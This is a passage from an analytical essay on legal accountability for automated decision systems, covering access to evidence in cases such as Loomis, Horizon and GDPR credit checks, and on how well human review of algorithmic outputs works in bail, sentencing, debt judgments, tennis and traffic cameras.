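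These figures can't show that wider access would have changed the results. Stewart concedes that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and that a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and go on to win. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people who are right. One person did all the coding. The loan example is still an argument for disclosing evidence, even without these figures.

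Access to evidence does not help claimants who have no legal case. Six claimants had full access to evidence about an online platform's algorithm but lost because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Stewart's proposed remedy, "counterfactual interrogation", would let people run the system again on altered facts. In one illustration, a hiring program gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. That would give her grounds for appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. She would not see the program's code, but the employer would have to run her tests on the same version that rejected her.

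The method suits programs that score people on a list of facts. It would have been little use with the motorway cameras, because the fault was in the timing between two machines and could be found only in their logs. It also cannot show whether a score predicts anything, since a program might respond sensibly to every change and still be wrong about most of the people it rated dangerous.

### A secret score at sentencing

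In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in a car used in a shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, officials assessed him with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and it rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

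Loomis saw his scores and the answers used to calculate them. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighted those answers because it regarded the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy denied him the right to be sentenced based on accurate information.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's argument that using a risk score calculated by a secret method to sentence him violated due process. It held that he could check the answers used to calculate his score, and that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. But the court also ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It required any report containing a score to include a written warning to judges that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies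 had raised questions about whether it rated minority offenders too harshly.

The first part of that reasoning wrongly assumes that correct answers guarantee a correct score. If a programmer had given one question ten times its proper weight, Loomis could have confirmed every answer without discovering the mistake. From the warning, a judge learns that a score may be too high, but not by how much or for whom, and so can only ignore the warning or guess at a correction.

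In the court's defence, nobody can inspect how a probation officer weighs the facts in a report either. But a lawyer can ask the officer in court what difference a particular fact made. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, needed the same information about his COMPAS assessment after the parole board turned him down in 2016. The law professor Rebecca Wexler recounts in *Code of Silence* (2017) that he had found a wrong answer in the assessment but could not show how much it mattered because the weights were secret. Running the program again with the right answer would have shown the difference in seconds.

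Outsiders were able to test COMPAS without its code. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups have different rates of recorded reoffending. This debate was possible because the county released scores and outcomes, which were more useful here than the formula would have been.

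### The code behind a DNA match

Swabs from a gun or a door handle often contain DNA from several people. Laboratories use software to judge whether a suspect is one of them, and it reports

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unknown person did instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. The result depends on how the programmer decided to treat faint signals and missing fragments, and reasonable programmers decide differently. In a New York murder case, analysis with the program STRmix linked the accused, Nick Hillary, to material from under the victim's fingernails. Earlier analysis of the same evidence with a rival program, TrueAllele, had been inconclusive. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the local laboratory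 had not done the necessary validation, and then acquitted Hillary.

Tests on samples from known people are the best evidence of a program's error rate, but only for the version and kind of sample tested. Developers argue that such tests make it unnecessary for anyone to read the code. New York City's medical examiner used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in more than 1,300 criminal cases, and for over five years opposed letting defence experts examine the code. After a federal judge allowed it in 2016, the expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed, which discarded some of the DNA data.

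Jeanna Matthews, Adams and colleagues measured the effect in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019) by running the program on 439 samples from the laboratory's validation study. The hidden function discarded data in 104 of them, and it shifted results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. A defendant who received only the likelihood ratio and a clear explanation of its meaning could not have discovered this.

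In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of TrueAllele to open its code to the defence under a protective order, which forbids experts to use or pass on what they see. The company had offered access on its own terms, with a $1 million penalty for mishandling the material. It also warned that reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. That estimate is a weak argument against access, because Adams did not need years to find the hidden function, and a language model can now search code of that length in an afternoon, although somebody still has to judge whether what it finds is a fault.

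### The presumption that computers work

American defendants have at least been able to argue about access. Defendants in England and Wales start from a worse position, because the courts presume that computers work properly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), whoever relies on the evidence does not have to prove that the software worked unless the defence can show that it may have been faulty.

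Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997.

The change came just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by a computer company that later became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the branch's sub-postmaster, and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, for a £74,000 theft that never happened. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data about the system.

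A presumption that software works is correct for nearly all accounts, but prosecutors act only on those with a reported shortfall, so the base rate of theft matters here too. If an accounting program reports a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts, and a manager steals from another one of every 10,000, a court that presumes every shortfall is genuine will convict as many innocent people as thieves.

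To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of faults, which Fujitsu kept in a record called the Known Error Log. When 555 sub-postmasters sued, the Post Office's lawyers at first dismissed the log as a red herring. It became central to the case, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that the older version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal began quashing the convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

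According to DIGIT, the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence rather than the presumption, and said that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. That is partly right, since an organisation willing to hide an error log might also sign a false certificate. But the presumption meant that the Post Office seldom had to produce anything about Horizon's reliability. If the prosecution had carried the burden of proving Horizon reliable, a missing log would have weakened its case instead of the defendant's.

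Section 69 was a weaker safeguard than it appeared. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's computerised tills. A better rule would require records that are hard to fake and easy to produce. In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that a party relying on a computer should first disclose the computer's known errors, security record and history of changes. The party would have to prove that no fault had affected the evidence only if this material raised a doubt.

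The presumption has not yet changed. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 and suggested that any change should cover software such as Horizon and automated fraud detection, but not breathalyser readings, photographs or text messages. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed treating simple rule-based systems, semi-automated tools and complex probabilistic AI differently. That distinction seems better than the ministry's, which would exempt the breathalyser because it merely "records" something, even though it also relies on software to produce its reading.

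In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and other peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to set conditions for admitting computer evidence. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported it. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew a revised version in March, after the minister promised to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, accepted this but said that it "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computers as reliable. In the same debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could prove a glitch without proper access to the system.

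The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft on 1 May 2026 for ministers to discuss with the peers. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee's agenda describes the draft as encouraging compliance with conditions that statutes already impose, so it would not abolish the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee signed in June, did not include the draft. They came into force in October without changing the part on hearsay, where the new rules were to go.

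The committee's worry about workload is reasonable, because almost every prosecution now includes something from a computer. *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), from CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, argues that courts and lawyers would soon settle what proof is enough. Foreign experience supports that. In the debate, as reproduced by Westminster Brief, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process. He pointed out that their courts have not ground to a halt.

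### Credit refusals and closed accounts

In the European Union, people can demand information about automated decisions without waiting for a trial. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The meaning of that phrase was unclear for years, until the EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

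A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that the customer might not pay. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the check, relied on trade secrecy when asked how it worked. The Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and understandable to that person, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

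The Court suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, a letter could say that the customer would have passed with two fewer late payments. The Court also tied the right to its purpose, which is to let people contest the decision. The Court's approach goes further than the general descriptions many companies used to send, but not as far as Stewart wants. The company still chooses which change to describe, and it might pick late payments when the customer suspects that the postcode made the difference. The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their data, so the customer can at least check whether the late payments were real.

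Under an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), credit agencies cannot avoid these duties by saying that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. As Stewart notes, the Court did not decide whether people may test the system.

Drivers have used the same rights against app companies. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected trade secrecy arguments from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered them to explain several automated decisions, including some that closed accounts or affected pay. Six months later another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply in full. Platform workers in the EU can now ask what data a system used about them, which factors counted and how these led to the result. The Platform Work Directive also requires companies to disclose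 the main parameters and their relative importance without being asked. A driver whose account was closed after a fall in ratings could therefore ask which ratings counted and point out, for example, that three of them came from journeys in the same traffic jam.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies fear that disclosure would hand their work to competitors, and some of their methods are worth protecting. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argued that protective orders binding defence experts protect companies well enough, and that courts should not let companies withhold evidence from a defendant altogether. The EU Court reached a similar compromise in C-203/22. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person affected may see.

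Public bodies can also settle the question of access before they buy. If a police force makes access for defence experts a condition of the contract, it won't have to argue about it in court. Abiri distinguishes between opacity caused by secrecy and opacity caused by complexity, and a contract can remove only the first. For models that nobody can fully explain, Abiri suggests stable published principles and short, plain letters explaining decisions with serious consequences. These would help people understand how an authority governs them, but a person wrongly accused of fraud would still need to see the evidence.

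Disclosing a threshold can also help people game it. How much this matters depends on what the system measures. A driver who stays just below a speed camera's published threshold still has to slow down. But fraud detection often relies on clues that a fraudster can alter while still committing fraud. If an office publishes the fact that it flags claims that share a bank account, fraudsters will learn to open more accounts. The office can reasonably keep such clues from the public while showing them to auditors and, in an individual case, to the defence.

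Stewart would limit each person to 50 test queries, partly to stop anyone from mapping the boundary between acceptance and refusal. That may work for a score that combines dozens of facts, but not for one that depends on a single number. If a lender refuses anyone whose income is below some figure between £0 and £100,000, an applicant can test £50,000, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Each query halves the range, so 17 are enough to find the threshold to within a pound. Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to test fraud detection systems, which is a better safeguard than the limit.

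Organisations can game the tests too. A company could program its system to ignore age when an applicant uses the testing page but count it against applicants in real decisions, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, and penalties for organisations that treat test queries differently from real applications.

### Registers with missing entries

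Critics also say that most disclosures go unread, and some laws have produced few disclosures. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Because the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, outsiders cannot tell whether a missing notice means that the employer broke the law, used an exempt tool or used none.

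Registers of public algorithms have the same problem. In February 2024, the British government said that central departments would have to publish a record of each algorithmic tool with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public. In November, *The Guardian* found that no Whitehall department had added a record since the announcement, and that the register listed only nine tools. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, counted 33 in January 2025, which was an improvement but still far fewer than were in use.

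Police forces are outside the requirement, though a few have published records voluntarily. *Technology Rules?* (2022), a House of Lords committee report, called for a compulsory register that would cover the police. Baroness Hamwee, a member of the committee, recalled in the March 2026 debate that it had found much enthusiasm for new technology in the justice system but no matching commitment to evaluating it (Parallel Parliament).

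New York's police must by law publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police reported that the department had largely met the letter of that law, but in language too general to allow a full assessment. A police force can evidently publish the required policies without giving defence lawyers useful information.

The failure of these registers is a reason to change what goes into them and who checks it. An entry that gives the threshold, the date of the last test and the number of wrongful findings would be useful to lawyers and journalists even if the public never read it. Authorities could also print the entry's number on every penalty notice, so that a driver whose notice had no number would know something was missing.

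## When human review works as a check

Human review can miss an automated system's errors, though authorities often cite it in answer to doubts about the system. Colorado's caseworkers checked the output of the state's faulty benefits software, yet hundreds of thousands of decisions were still wrong.

In human review, a person examines a system's output, before or after it takes effect, with power to change it. It can work as a check only if the reviewer has:

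- information beyond the output itself, such as the original evidence and the rule the system applied
- enough time to read it
- the competence to judge it
- authority to depart from the output
- nothing to lose by departing from it, whether through missed targets, extra paperwork or blame

Colorado's caseworkers apparently lacked the information. The illegal income limits were in the code, and the caseworkers saw only what came out of it.

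The timing of review affects which of these conditions is hardest to meet. Someone who checks every case before a decision takes effect usually has little time for each one and sees only what the system recorded. Someone who hears appeals has fewer cases and can listen to the person affected, but by then the harm has often begun, and many people with good cases never appeal. In tennis and baseball, a person decides and a machine reviews, so an evaluator has to ask how the prospect of correction changes the person's decisions.

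### Errors caught and errors added

A reviewer can correct a wrong output, but can also spoil a right one. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes by mistake. After review,

share of decisions still wrong = e×(1−c) + (1−e)×d

Review reduces errors only if e×c is greater than (1−e)×d, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and d is the share of right outputs the reviewer makes wrong. If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer corrects 60 per cent of those, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer changes more than about 3 per cent of the right outputs. A more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to spoil, so reviewers have to be more selective about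 what they change as software improves.

Agreement rates do not separate *c* from *d*. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95 per cent of the time. If VioGén was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the officers may have corrected every error, or they may equally have missed every error and changed about 5 per cent of the right ratings, doubling the number of mistakes.

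Airports can measure *c* directly. Software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether they spotted each one. A benefits office could do something similar with old claims it has already settled carefully. It could attach wrong recommendations to some and right ones to others, then count how often reviewers changed each kind.

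### Green's argument against oversight policies

Many laws rest on the assumption that human review works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's output, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

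Green argues that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. They defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it, and when they override it, they mostly do so in the wrong cases. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as the matches were. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Explaining the output may make matters worse by increasing people's trust in wrong advice.

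Green also objects on political grounds that a promise of human review makes a doubtful system acceptable to legislators and courts, and gives its owners someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, their chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed sloppy investigation. Green replies that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible than the detectives, because they had chosen to use a poorly tested system.

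Green also criticizes the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on Eric Loomis's sentence, which let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green finds this contradictory because a score that cannot alter any sentence is useless, and one that can alter sentences brings back the problem that worried the court. The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, since a high score might properly prompt a judge to reread the file and find a good reason there for a different sentence. The score would then have changed the result without being the reason for it. But an appeal court could not easily tell that judge from one who had simply followed the score.

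The evidence on overrides is also more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Green cites a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design might help, such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's.

Green argues that even perfect reviewers would not be enough, because they would make it harder to oppose a tool that a government should not use at all. Removing the reviewers would not answer this objection, because it is to the tool itself. Green proposes that agencies publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then win approval from the public or an elected body before using it. If officials would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop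 using it.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS is less pessimistic. It treats human review as one safeguard among several, and describes the assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of it, with an example of each.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky |
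| It will pass unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Its output does not affect the reviewer's judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI suggested the wrong reading |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a reoffending score |
| The reviewer has real authority | Outside advisers could not alter the algorithm that set exam grades in 2020 |
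| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override flight-control software |
| The reviewer has a workable way to intervene | Some Polish job centre managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve review | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Review makes up for a weak system | Cancer doctors lacked the time to challenge IBM Watson's advice |
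| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a domestic violence score |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it hit a pedestrian |
| Reviewers intend to do it | Robodebt staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices |

Some of these examples apply poorly to fines and benefits, because a pilot or safety driver has seconds to react, while an official reviewing a fine can take a day. The attention problem applies better, because people who check hundreds of correct outputs in a row tend to stop looking for errors.

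Other failures came from choices that the organisation could have made differently. Polish managers could have allowed overrides, and the Australian government could have dropped its targets. Those changes would restore the conditions for review, but they might not give reviewers a motive to do it well. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. A reviewer with plenty of time and authority may therefore still do little for the person affected by the decision, especially if a wrongful refusal saves the reviewer's employer money.

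As for whether people and machines do better together, the answer depends on the task, and experiments with real decisions have given different results.

### Bail in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person may go home on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must deposit cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The assessment used the person's age, charge and criminal record to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. A local formula then turned the scores into a recommendation.

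Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Commissioners' decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70 per cent of the time when they had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when they had. They did not simply follow the tool. Overall, it recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases and the commissioners required it in 25 per cent.

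As in the New York bail study, nobody could observe how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it, but randomisation still made it possible to compare how many people in each group had bail imposed unnecessarily. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 750 who would behave well on a signature bond. If commissioners give a signature bond to 600 of the 750 in one group and 620 in the other, they impose unnecessary bail on 150 people in the first group and 130 in the second, a difference of 20. Nobody can observe the figure of 750, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so the difference is 20 whatever that figure is.

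On this measure, the recommendations did not significantly change the commissioners' accuracy. Following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white people. Whether the commissioners did better than the tool overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with wrongly releasing someone without bail. For violent crime, the commissioners were clearly better even if unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad.

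This is evidence against Green's claim that people usually override algorithms for the worse. But it doesn't show that combining the commissioners' judgment with the tool improved decisions, because the commissioners did just as well without it. The county also chose the formula that turned scores into recommendations, and a more lenient one might have made the tool look better. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that Llama 3, a language model, was also too harsh when they gave it the same facts, though results from a model that old are weak evidence about current ones.

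*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, suggests why so little changed. The tool did influence some decisions. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent were released on a signature bond with the tool and 58 per cent without it. Yet 28 per cent of people in the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. People with high scores were only slightly more likely to miss court than people with low scores. The researchers estimated that bail changed the behaviour of only about one person in twenty. If so, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could have done little about crime by setting bail differently.

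*Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, to work out how to improve it. Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine* that, across the wider research on bail and sentencing, AI advice has so far had modest effects at most.

### Why Virginia's judges departed from the score

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off score, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail, with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges evidently paid attention to the score, but they gave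 the alternative to fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended it for, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because of the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants. If the judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that always following the recommendations would have led to fewer people being locked up but longer sentences for the young.

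The judge would say that sentencing has purposes besides preventing reoffending, and the law in most places would support that view. A lenient sentence for a 19-year-old may serve those purposes, yet it would count as a bad override if these decisions were judged only by reoffending. Some of *d* is therefore disagreement about the aim, and an authority has to decide which departures it wants before it can count the unwanted ones.

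Some departures are hard to defend on any view of sentencing. Virginia's judges were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. After the state introduced the scores, racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had most influence. An average override rate would hide the difference in leniency, so an evaluator needs the rate for each group at each score.

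### Four minutes per judgment

In Los Angeles, court lawyers have the authority and the training to reject a bad claim, but very little time. Debt buyers purchase unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Only 6 per cent of defendants in the city's debt cases respond, and when they don't, the debt buyer can ask for a default judgment. The court's lawyers must then check more than a dozen legal requirements in about 55 pages of documents. They handle as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each.

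Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a debt too old to enforce, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 per cent, the company that sued had asked for too much, and 32 per cent contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment.

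The research assistants who did the audit took an average of 14 minutes per case. Reviewing 30,000 cases a year takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each, roughly the work of one full-time lawyer, and would take about 7,000 hours at 14 minutes each. By this rough estimate, the largest trial court in the United States could review these cases properly by hiring two or three more people.

The researchers tested a different solution, an AI assistant that indicates whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passage it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group of them. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes per case. With the assistant, average accuracy on each requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and the time spent fell by about a quarter. Students using the assistant sometimes accepted wrong advice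 on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes.

Students with the assistant spotted 94 per cent of the inflated claims, compared with 61 per cent for those without it. The assistant helped less with defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, where the figures were 82 and 73 per cent. The test contained only 11 such defects, so that difference amounts to one defect.

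The larger gap was between the students and the court. The court had rejected none of a random sample of more than 90 requests, although six had defects of that serious kind. Even the students without AI had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's lawyers, which may have helped as much as the AI did. A trial with the court's own lawyers, working at their normal pace with and without the checklist, would measure how much the checklist helps.

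The study also helps to answer an old argument against human review, which both Green and EDPS cite. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install a machine because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. She called this an impossible task. It is close to impossible if the reviewer has to repeat the machine's reasoning, but a lawyer can check a quoted payment date against the original page in seconds, even if finding that page would have taken several minutes.

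A quotation helps less when the assistant has missed the problem. For one requirement, evidence of the debtor's last known address, students with the assistant caught 63 per cent of the defects and students without it caught 68 per cent. The difference is again only one case, but it is in the direction one would expect if people stop searching once they have a plausible quotation.

### When a machine can overrule the umpire

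Professional tennis introduced Hawk-Eye reviews in 2006. Line judges and umpires still made the first call, but a player could challenge it, and the crowd then saw on a large screen whether the officials had been wrong. Some worried that officials would take less care once a machine could correct them.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) tested whether tennis officials become careless when their calls can be reviewed. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so they could compare officials' first calls in 109 men's singles matches without reviews and 589 with them. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with reviews, but the difference was not statistically significant. They found no sign that officials had become careless.

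The kinds of mistakes did change, because officials became more likely to call close balls in. Before reviews were introduced, officials made wrong "in" calls on about 25 per cent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. That rate rose by 8.6 percentage points afterwards, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points.

This is probably because the two mistakes had different consequences for the officials. If they called a ball in and Hawk-Eye showed it was out, the challenger normally won the point and the match went on. A wrong "out" call had already stopped the rally, so the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players could dispute that decision too. Within a match, officials also became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call.

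Tournaments did not adopt reviews at random. Among events with matches both before and after the change, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller and no longer statistically significant. Calls within individual matches are separate evidence of the shift, though, and it countered officials' known tendency to call good balls out. Officials called in 43 per cent of balls within 20 mm of the line before reviews and 49 per cent afterwards, which is closer to the correct share if roughly half of those balls were in.

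A buyer can't estimate a review system's value just by applying it to people's past mistakes, because officials' behaviour can change once their calls are reviewed. Almog and colleagues calculate that this change made Hawk-Eye worth about a third more than such an estimate would suggest, if uncorrected wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls are equally bad. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, the change made Hawk-Eye worth less than the estimate.

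The same could happen outside sport. If a benefits office used software to review only the claims its staff approved, staff would soon learn that wrong approvals led to embarrassment, while wrong refusals usually had no consequences for them. They would probably refuse more of the doubtful claims. The office could avoid this by having the software review refusals as well.

### Reviewing camera fines in bulk

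Cameras that look for phones and unfastened seat belts take far more pictures than people could inspect. The Queensland Audit Office reported in *Managing the Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that cameras in the Australian state made about 208 million checks in 2024, leading to about 114,000 fines, or about one for every 1,800 checks. Software discards nearly all the pictures and flags the rest. A contractor's staff examine the flagged pictures, and state officials then decide whether to issue a fine.

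Reviewers in such a process can prevent wrongful fines, but they can't find missed breaches, because they never see the pictures that the software discards. They also can't correct mistakes made after they have finished. Queensland's reviewers may have judged every photograph correctly, but the state admitted in 2023 that it had wrongly suspended about 1,800 driving licences because a computer had given drivers double penalty points for seat-belt offences that did not qualify.

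Cameras on New York City's buses photograph vehicles that block bus lanes and stops, and city staff are supposed to review the evidence before a ticket goes out. NBC New York reported in 2024 that drivers had received about 3,800 tickets in error, more than 870 of them for legally parked cars. A reviewer can't tell from a photograph whether a car is legally parked without knowing the rules for that stretch of kerb. If the reviewers relied on the system for those rules, they could confirm only that the car was there.

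A second reviewer often misses the same mistakes as the first. Suppose software flags 100 drivers, of whom 20 did nothing wrong, and a reviewer mistakenly approves fines for one in ten of those 20. Two innocent drivers are fined. If a second reviewer must also approve each fine, and makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, the expected number falls to 0.2. But if both reviewers look at a photograph in which a dark shirt hides the seat belt, they will probably make the same mistake, and the number will stay close to two. In such cases, a second photograph from another angle would prevent more wrongful fines than a second reviewer.

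Dark shirts were a difficulty in a spring 2026 trial of eight AI cameras in Athens. According to leaked figures in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, the system produced about 13,000 citations in April and May. Police officers had reviewed 5,500 of them and approved 400. They rejected 3,800 speeding citations because the cameras had measured average speed over a distance. Greek law did not yet allow that as evidence, which should have been checked before the system was switched on.

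The officers rejected the other 1,300 citations, which were for phones, seat belts and similar offences, largely because the software had misread the pictures. It mistook vapes and other dark objects for phones, and reported unbelted passengers in empty seats. Even if all 400 approved citations were for these offences, the officers found fewer than a quarter of those they examined valid. Carscoops writes that drivers were fined because of such errors, but also that officers remove the errors before tickets go out, so it is unclear how many drivers were fined over an empty seat.

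The Athens officers' review worked as a check, but it was slow, with 7,500 citations still waiting. Frequent errors also made it easier for the officers to stay alert, because someone who rejects nine citations in every ten expects the next one to be wrong. If the software improves until only one in a hundred is wrong, the same officers will find this much harder, and the authority will be under pressure to give them less time.

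According to official figures, Greece confirmed 2,453 citations between late March and late May. Drivers objected to 420 of them, and the authorities accepted 52 objections, mostly for medical emergencies. The government treated this low number as proof that the system was reliable, but overturn rates cannot show that. The emergencies show why review before a fine can't replace an appeal, since a photograph may not show the reviewing officer that someone in the car needed a hospital.

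### Uber and the Platform Work Directive

The GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, so European courts have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. Green notes that the GDPR's wording gives companies an incentive to add a person who merely approves the output.

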